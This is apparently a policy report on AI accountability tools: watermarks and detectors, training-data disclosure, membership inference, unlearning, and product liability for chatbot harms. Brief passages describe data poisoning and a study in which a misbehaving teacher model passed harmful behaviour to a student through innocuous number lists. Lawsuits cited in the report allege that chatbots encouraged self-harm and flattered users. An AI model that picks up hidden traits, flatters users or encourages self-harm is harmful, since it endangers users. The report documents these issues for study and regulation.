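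One response is to mark real content. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to let users embed a hidden disclosure in what they record. The requirement applies to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028. As convincing fakes become common, a signature could be better evidence that a photograph is real than the absence of an AI label. But a witness who films a police shooting on an old phone can't sign the video, and viewers shouldn't treat it as fake for that reason. Some witnesses will also want to stay anonymous, so it matters that the disclosure is optional for users.

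### Watermarks in weights, shared detectors and laboratory tests

A watermark built into a model's weights would extend marking to open models. It would have to survive the ordinary changes that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, without making the model noticeably worse. A developer could check this by releasing a marked model and letting independent teams fine-tune, compress and merge it for six months without trying to remove the mark. If detectors still recognised 90% of the altered models' 800-token texts, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, lawmakers could reasonably require such marks in open weights. Deliberate removal needs a separate test that measures how difficult it is. Models that people have already downloaded would remain unmarked even if the watermark passed.

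Detectors are a more immediate problem, because each one normally recognises only its own company's watermark. IPTC points out that fact-checkers have to upload a suspicious image to one provider's tool after another. There is some consolidation, as OpenAI uses Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark alongside C2PA metadata, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The EU code requires signatories to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027. They can query one another's tools, build a joint detector or add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use.

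These options differ in how often they raise false alarms. If a shared service ran 100 independent text detectors, each with the threshold of 130 green words in 200, about 13,000 of ten million human-written texts would set off at least one detector. A signpost avoids most of these false alarms because the service runs only the detector it points to, but an attacker may be able to remove or fake the signpost. The service could also require a higher z, but it would then miss more short texts.

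Public detectors also help attackers, who can use them to check whether they have removed a mark. The code recommends limiting the number of queries, but such limits would hinder a fact-checker who has a thousand images to check after a terrorist attack. Verified accounts for journalists and researchers would be a reasonable compromise. Detector sharing would be good enough if one tool could name the right generator for 95% of marked items from 20 providers, with a combined false-alarm rate of at most one in a million.

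Regulators also have no agreed way to judge whether a watermark is robust. The European Commission's code lists the alterations a watermark should withstand, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and printing followed by scanning, but it doesn't set a threshold for passing. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their watermarks with their own benchmarks, so two companies can both report success after measuring different things.

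An accredited laboratory would need a fixed list of alterations, a stated strength for each, and test items that developers haven't seen. It would also need a team of attackers with a set budget, because a watermark that survives every routine edit may still be easy to remove on purpose. Measuring the false alarm rate requires the largest samples. By the same arithmetic as for China's chatbot tests, showing that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made image in a million requires testing it on about three million such images with no false alarms.

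The standard would be ready for use in law if two laboratories, working separately, measured detection rates within two percentage points of each other for the same watermark. Their results should also predict detection rates outside the laboratory. Researchers could check this by posting 1,000 marked images on each large platform, downloading them and counting how many marks a detector still finds.

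## Disclosure of training data

The EU and California require developers to describe the data they used to train their models. A novelist might use such a description to find out whether a developer copied her book, and a newspaper might use it to check whether a developer had crawled its site despite a request not to. But the finished weights contain no readable record of the training data, so both mostly have to trust the developer's description.

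### The EU's template and California's AB 2013

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-weight one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its main demands are:

- The provider names each large public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type (text, images and so on) used in training.
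- It lists the internet domains from which its own crawlers took the most content, down to the top 10% of all domains. Small firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- It names any model on the market that generated synthetic training data.
- For each type of data, it picks one of three broad size bands.

Providers don't have to list individual works in the template, because the Commission decided that listing them would go beyond a summary. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work.

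The cutoffs leave room for large omissions. If a developer used public datasets totaling 10 trillion tokens, it wouldn't have to name any dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens. It could leave out a collection of 200,000 books, which at 100,000 tokens each has only 20 billion. The domain list also omits pages the developer got from someone else's archive, such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public collection of web pages.

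California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

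Elon Musk's xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026), and the company appealed. In July, California's Attorney General replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, since it makes developers give facts that help consumers choose a product (brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). CAIDP, a group that supports the law, expected the appeal court to rule before the end of 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

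xAI's argument is stronger the more detail the law demands. The company has published an EU summary for its Grok 4.5 model, apparently without giving away its methods. If California accepts something equally general, xAI loses few secrets, but the public learns little. Requiring precise sources and quantities would be more useful to the public but would also strengthen xAI's case.

### The first information requests

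The AI Office made its first formal requests in August 2026, some of them about copyright and transparency. It asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it wrote to developers that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered its informal questions. Developers of the most advanced models got separate questions about safety and security. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission didn't name the recipients. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

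Many developers had been slow to publish summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four in a January 2026 search, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The count had reached 39 by early August, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, which includes two of these researchers, now lists 80. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. Some of the increase comes from new models, so it isn't clear how much the letters contributed.

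The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler. This may matter more than the form, because employees who have worked with the dataset can contradict a false summary, which outsiders usually can't do.

### A summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the model's release in September. According to the summary, OpenAI used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it collected as late as 6 August 2026. OpenAI also used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to follow robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should not access.

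The size figures are less informative than they look because the top band has no upper limit. Maynard points out that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion weights all fall into it.

OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which version it used. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every few weeks, so a newspaper can't look up which of its pages were in the one OpenAI used. The template asks for a list of web domains, but OpenAI describes types of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". It lists no private datasets and describes them only as spanning diverse domains. In response to the question of whether it has licensed data from copyright owners, OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no and explains that it enters into broad partnerships.

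OpenAI also reports that its crawled data dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. The summary doesn't explain the earlier start date. Some of the material may have come from an older crawl by another organisation, or the date may refer to the pages rather than to the crawl.

The AI Accountability Lab gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is typical for a large developer. Smaller open projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, got the best grades. In August, the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. The grades measure how complete and usable a summary is, not whether it is true, so a detailed but false summary could get an A+.

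*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data transparency policies to nutrition labels and argues that they often miss their aims because lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. Training summaries are also harder to check than nutrition labels. The AI Office can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 to compare a summary with the provider's internal records, but it can't confirm from the model's weights that those records are complete. The disclosure duty is therefore "weakened" when the regulator enforces it, and "fails" when an outsider tries to check the summary against the model.

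The shortage of evidence has already affected a court case. A Hungarian press publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two of them about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which advises the Court of Justice, treats those two as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer queries, but a chatbot can do that by looking up a page when a user asks. The Commission's template doesn't require providers to disclose material used in this way.

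### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic method and tests it on classifiers, including some built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

To test a language model, the tester starts by calculating a score for the document. The simplest score is the loss, the model's average surprise at each token, because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. But a simple children's story has a low loss even for a model that has never seen it. Testers therefore often subtract the loss of another model:

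score = loss of the tested model − loss of a reference model

A strongly negative score means that the tested model finds the document unusually easy to predict.

To interpret a novel's score of −0.3, the tester needs to know how similar novels score when the model has not trained on them. This requires a comparison group of documents that are known to be absent from the training data but otherwise resemble the novel.

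The tester then sets a threshold and treats any document that scores below it as training data. If 1% of the comparison group scores below the threshold, the false-positive rate is 1%, so the tester would wrongly accuse the developer of training on one in every 100 unused documents. The detection rate is the share of training documents that score below the same threshold.

### Results on language models

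*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) evaluated existing tests for whether a document was in a model's training data, using models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public. In most settings the tests were barely more accurate than guessing. Developers train on enormous datasets and usually go through them only a few times, so a single document has little effect on the model. Used and unused documents are also hard to tell apart because an unused article may share whole sentences with a used one.

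Stronger tests do better but require more computation. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) evaluates a test called LiRA, in which the tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the tested model's score fits better. The test worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. An outsider could never afford to run it on a frontier model.

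Training records should be easier to detect in fine-tuned models, since the fine-tuning data is small and the model is often trained on it several times. Even so, in one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best test detected 30% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 10%, and only about 5% at a rate of 1%.

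A test that detects 5% of the documents used in training and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones can be useful or nearly worthless, depending on what share of the tested documents the developer used. Suppose authors test 10,000 books. If the developer used half of them, the test flags 250 used books and 50 unused ones, so a flag is right five times out of six. If the developer used only 100, the test flags 5 used books and 99 unused ones.

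Someone with many documents can do better by pooling them. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that the tests work on large language models only in this way. If training shifts each article's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, a single article is almost useless as evidence. But the average of n independent articles has a chance fluctuation √n times smaller, so with 1,000 of them the shift becomes

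0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations

which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. A newspaper with a large archive could use this, although a novelist with three books could not.

### No valid comparison group

Pooling also magnifies any mistake in the comparison group. If the newspaper's house style makes its articles a tenth of a standard deviation easier to predict than the comparison articles, the pooled result is again 3.2, even if the developer used none of the newspaper's articles.

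*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) mainly objects that testers can't calculate the false-positive rate. To do that, they would have to know how the model would have scored the document if it had not trained on it. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what was in the training set, and nobody can afford to retrain the model without the document. For comparison, testers have often used texts published after the model's training ended, which can't have been in the training set. But those texts mention newer events and people, so a program can often distinguish them from older ones without using the model. According to Puerto and colleagues, shortcuts like this usually explain why the tests seemed to work on large language models.

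Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag records that were not used in training but closely resemble ones that were. A developer would exploit this in court. Rezaei and Liu imagine an investigator who presents a positive result to a jury, and a company that replies by showing how often the same test is wrong about similar records. For a novelist, those records might be fan sites and long reviews that quote her book.

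Membership inference on a single document does not prove that a model was trained on that document. A court might still accept a suggestive result as a reason to order the developer to open its records, which would be much better evidence.

### What memorised passages prove

A model that reproduces a long passage word for word gives much stronger evidence that the passage was in its training data. If a model that had never seen a 50-token passage guessed each token correctly half the time, it would produce the whole passage with a probability of 0.5^50, or about one in a quadrillion. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of extraction as sound proof. Extraction doesn't show where the developer got the text, which may have come from a website that quoted it. The tester also has to make sure the model wasn't searching the web.

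GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, a Munich court found the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by coincidence, and held that the models contained copies of them, which infringed copyright. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data, so the dispute was about whether the weights stored them. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a London judge had decided that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the pictures. The cases involved different works, models and laws, but a rights owner can't yet assume that evidence of memorisation will win a case.

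For most works, a model's output never provides evidence that the work was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the figure was 0.13%. Famous books are widely copied and quoted online, so their sentences appear many times in training data. Lesser-known authors will therefore usually have the least evidence. Developers can also train a hosted model to refuse to recite texts, which removes the evidence even though the model still has them memorised.

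### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a complete and honest list of training data may mislead readers about what a model learned. The experiment with 250 planted documents showed that a tiny part of a dataset can have a large effect on a model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that the relevant information may not be visible in any document.

Researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the model the teacher came from, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the trait had no such effect. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to behave badly.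 Although the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, the student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

A short calculation suggests why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J a matrix that describes how the outputs for some input depend on the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about JΔ. One step of training the student to imitate the teacher, with step size η, changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

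Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the input is about.

The argument applies only when the student and teacher start from the same weights. In the experiments, the trait usually didn't pass between models that started from different weights. The tasks were also artificial, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is when such data makes up a small part of a frontier model's training. Still, companies often use one version of a model to produce training data for another. The EU's template asks for the names of the models that generated synthetic data. It should also ask whether those models share starting weights with the new model. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, which makes the effect less likely, but it doesn't name the internal and third-party models that also supplied data.

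### Orders to delete a model

The harshest penalty for using unlawfully obtained data is having to delete the model, which the US Federal Trade Commission has imposed in several settlements. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete the face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data from children whose parents hadn't given permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the pictures from its face recognition system and anything developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

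Without orders to delete models, a company could pay a fine and keep the benefit of the data. But the models covered by these orders were small and specialised. Deleting a frontier model because of one document in a million would destroy a very expensive product that many people rely on. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

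A company can erase a model it hosts, but the regulator has to trust that no backup survives. Copying therefore weakens a deletion order for hosted models, and makes both deletion orders and recalls fail for open weights. Derivatives are harder to define than copies. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Under similar wording, an order against GPT-5.4 might extend to GPT-6 Astra, which learned from GPT-5.4's output, and to any later model that learns from GPT-6 Astra. A regulator would have to decide where to stop, and could trace the chain only through the developers' records.

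### What unlearning can show

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of certain data without discarding the model. The result is compared with a model retrained from scratch without that data. One exact method divides the data into parts, for example 20, and trains a separate model on each, so that removing a document requires retraining only one model. But 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the data are usually weaker than one trained on all of it, so the method is poorly suited to large language models.

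The methods that need less computation adjust the finished weights until the model performs badly on the unwanted material. *TOFU* (Maini et al., 2024) tested several of them with 200 invented authors, who couldn't appear in earlier training data. Each result could therefore be compared with a model that had never seen those authors, and none of the methods matched it well. Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had still been in the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it this way.

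A good test result can't prove that a company removed a document's influence from a model. Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so nobody can confirm removal from the weights alone. They concluded that an auditor has to check the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is "weakened" as a way to stop a hosted model from reproducing a text, which an output filter can also do. Unlearning "fails" as proof that the text has left no trace.

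### Planted records, held-out data and sealed lists

Rights owners could create better evidence before anyone trains on their work by planting test records, known as canaries, as Zhang and colleagues propose. A publisher writes 1,000 equally plausible nonsense sentences, chooses one at random, puts it in an online edition and keeps the rest secret. If the developer never used that edition, there is exactly a one in 1,000 chance that the model predicts the chosen sentence more easily than all the others. For two books with separate canaries, the chance of this happening with both is one in a million. Because the choice is random, the unused sentences form a valid comparison group, which ordinary membership inference lacks.

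Canary sentences can't help with books already in circulation, and a developer's cleaning software may delete them because they look odd. They would be reliable enough to use in court if they passed a blind trial of 100 models. Testers would have to identify at least 90% of the models trained on the planted editions, even after normal data cleaning, and make no more than one false accusation in 1,000 tests. Regulators could use the same trial to test unlearning, since a model that has forgotten an edition should no longer assign its canary a higher probability than similar sentences.

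Developers could provide comparison groups for everything else. Before training, a developer would withhold a random 1% of the documents from each source and give the list to an independent body. The withheld documents would have the same dates, subjects and style as the ones used. The set would be good enough if a program that saw only the texts scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at telling used documents from withheld ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The developer would lose a little training data, and the method wouldn't reveal a source that the developer had concealed altogether.

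A data record fixed at the time of training would help most with disputes about particular works. The developer would hash every document, then hash the whole list of hashes and deposit the result with a regulator, so that it couldn't alter the list later without being caught. For ten billion documents at 32 bytes each, the list would take up 320 gigabytes, a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models. An author could then ask whether her book was on the list. Since changing one comma changes a document's hash, the record would also need fingerprints that survive small edits. Auditors could test the system with 1,000 documents that they had independently confirmed were or were not used, and expect at least 990 correct answers. The developer could still have trained on documents it left off the list, and ruling that out would require a proof linking the dataset to the finished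 weights.

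## Liability for harm done by a model

Liability applies after a model has hurt someone, unlike audits, labels and disclosure duties, which apply beforehand. The injured person or their family sues, and the developer pays if a court finds that a defective product or carelessness caused the harm. No regulator has to test the model first. But the claimant has to show what caused the harm, and nobody can examine a language model the way investigators examine a cracked brake.

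### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software is a product. Models that reached the market earlier stay under the old law unless their developers modify them substantially, which can happen through a software update.

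Under the new rules, a claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software is a product even when people only use it over the internet, so the rules cover hosted chatbots. Damage includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private property or data. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count on their own. Only natural persons can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't use rules like these to recover the cost of July's break-in.

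Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as the public can rightly expect. The recitals add that a warning doesn't make a defective product safe and that foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that nobody programmed the model to give a harmful answer.

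A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence, including documents the developer has to compile for the purpose. Judges must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets. They must presume a defect if:

- the developer doesn't disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty to keep logs, or
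- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such defects. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is "likely". One example of such difficulty in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

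A developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that its own tests missed the defect is not enough, even if the failure is rare among countless possible inputs. For a hosted model, the relevant period includes the time the developer controls it, so the defence should stop working once users have reported the failure. Member states may restrict this defence.

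The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model is exempt, while a firm that builds a product on that model is liable for the product's defects. The exemption is less clear for companies that publish weights, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. A developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service may be liable. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, and a file of weights without the training code may not qualify.

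In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive, such as those for discrimination, still depend largely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

### Chatbot deaths in American courts

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on the app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the company designed the app to manipulate users by making its characters seem like real people.

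The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument for the time being, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product liability claims proceed, including those against Google and the founders, as Futurism reported.

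Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its defects, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The EU's recitals make a similar distinction by excluding information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because the same weights produce both its manner and its advice. Claimants therefore do better to challenge features that a developer could change without suppressing any particular idea, such as the app's memory or its age checks.

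Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused Sewell's death. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group involved in the suit, still listed the case as active after a February update.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents, and that OpenAI could have cut off such conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their defect claim rests on what an ordinary customer would expect of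 a safe product.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

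In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned (*Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI had supported joining the cases, and the Raines had opposed it. Five of the eight cases in the original motion concern deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs blame features such as ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users. The proceeding hasn't produced a verdict, and lawyers expected four more suits to join it in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

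Bernard and Hendrix also describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and Iowa adds a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The main charge avoids much of the difficulty in the private cases, because a state can generally prove that a company misled consumers without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

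### Six extra harms and no winning claim

Some injuries have a fairly direct link to a model's answer. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. If the chat contains that schedule and she followed it, an expert can say what stopping the drug would do. The link is less direct in suicide cases, because suicide usually has several causes and many people who confide in a chatbot are already in danger.

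Suppose that a chatbot raises the yearly rate of some serious harm among its users from 1.0 to 1.6 per 100,000. Among a million users, 16 people then suffer the harm instead of 10. With no other information, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of these cases is

(1.6 − 1.0) / 1.6 = 37.5%

American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the chance that the model caused each claimant's harm is 37.5%, all 16 claimants lose, and the developer pays nothing for the six extra harms. Claimants can win on statistics alone only if the model more than doubles the risk. If the risk rises to 2.1 per 100,000, the chance is 52%, so all 21 claimants could win, and the developer would pay for 21 harms even though it caused 11.

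The calculation can also understate the chatbot's role, because it uses only the net change. A chatbot might talk three people out of harming themselves and cause harm to nine others. The total is still 10 − 3 + 9 = 16, but the chatbot caused nine of those cases, or 56%. Courts can't distinguish this situation from the simpler one by comparing rates.

Even the rates would be hard to measure. A study would need about 5.7 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.6 per 100,000 at the usual significance level. Simply comparing users with non-users wouldn't work, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Researchers could learn more when a developer gives a new safeguard to a random half of its users first, but they would have to link accounts to health records, which raises privacy concerns.

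### Presumptions and payment by risk

Evidence from the conversation can change the odds in a particular case. A 37.5% chance means odds of 0.6 to 1. Suppose the log contains a pattern three times as common in cases the chatbot caused as in the rest. The odds rise to 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance, which is enough for the claimant to win. Nobody has measured such a ratio for chatbots, so for now juries must judge the transcript without one.

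The EU's presumptions help claimants who can't get that far. They determine which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but each claimant still recovers full damages or none. The Directive doesn't say how probable a "likely" cause has to be, and a court could decide that 37.5% is too low. If courts instead presumed causation in all 16 cases and the developer couldn't rebut it, the developer would pay for 16 harms after causing six.

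Liability in proportion to risk would remove that jump. Each of the 16 claimants would receive 37.5% of the damages. At $10 million per harm, the developer would pay

16 × 0.375 × $10 million = $60 million

which is the full cost of six harms. Courts have tried related ideas. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women who couldn't identify which company had made the drug that injured them recover from several manufacturers by market share. Britain's highest court divided liability for asbestos cancer by contribution to risk in 2006, but Parliament restored full liability for that disease within months.

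The main objection is that proportional payment is unfair to individuals. The six people whom the chatbot harmed get too little, and the other ten get money for harm it didn't cause. The method also needs an agreed estimate of the risk, and a tiny increase in risk could lead to thousands of claims that cost more to process than they are worth. A compensation fund that developers pay into according to estimated harm would handle small increases better. Proportional payment in court makes more sense where the increase is substantial, the studies are good and the evidence about individual cases is poor.

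### Variable outputs, replaced versions and altered copies

Developers often blame the user's prompts. OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use by discussing self-harm with ChatGPT. In a federal case about a shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under the EU Directive, contract terms can't exclude liability and courts consider foreseeable misuse, but they may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

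Because outputs depend on prompts and partly on chance, an expert who repeats a question may get a harmless answer. This weakens liability, but a complete log can still prove what the model produced that day. The lack of a readable cause inside the model also weakens liability, though the EU's presumptions make up for part of the missing proof.

The version that did the harm may no longer be available. The coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and OpenAI has since retired that model from ChatGPT. The name GPT-4o also covered several versions, including the excessively flattering one that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If an expert tests a later version, it may be safer or more dangerous than the one in the case.

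Exact copying helps claimants, though, if the developer has kept the right version. The EU's recitals let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every user of one model version gets the same weights, whereas cars in a series can differ slightly. The claimant still has to show that the hidden instructions and safety filters were the same.

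Responsibility is harder to assign once several people have altered a model. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes companies that supply data and computing power from those that make models or build apps. When a model's weights are open, many more people can be involved. One might remove the safeguards, another might merge the result with a second model, and a small firm might then put it into a companionship app.

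Under the EU Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer. The firm behind the app is therefore the easiest to sue, and it can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party. The original developer can argue that its model wasn't defective when released. A claimant could reply that safeguards anyone can remove for tens of dollars were a defect from the start, but no court has settled that. If an anonymous hobbyist made the harmful change and the victim ran the file at home, there may be nobody to sue. Copying makes liability fail in that case, although a victim could still sue the provider of a hosted model.

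### What liability can reach

Liability still works when a model has an enormous number of possible inputs, a property that makes many tests fail. A regulator has to guess in advance which failures matter, whereas a court considers one that has already happened. The prospect of paying damages also gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. Because the developer knows most about the model and controls most of the evidence, it makes sense for the developer to bear much of the burden of proof.

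But courts are slow. Garcia settled nearly two years after her son's death, and the Raines' case is still unresolved 20 months after Adam's death. OpenAI released many models in that time. Settlements also leave other developers without a ruling to follow. And separate courts can reach different conclusions about the same events. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself proceed against OpenAI, although the mother's estate was already suing in state court, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

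A defendant also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with assets of $2 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can expect to pay only 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million a year. Liability alone therefore gives it little reason to spend $50 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, although society would gain ten times as much.

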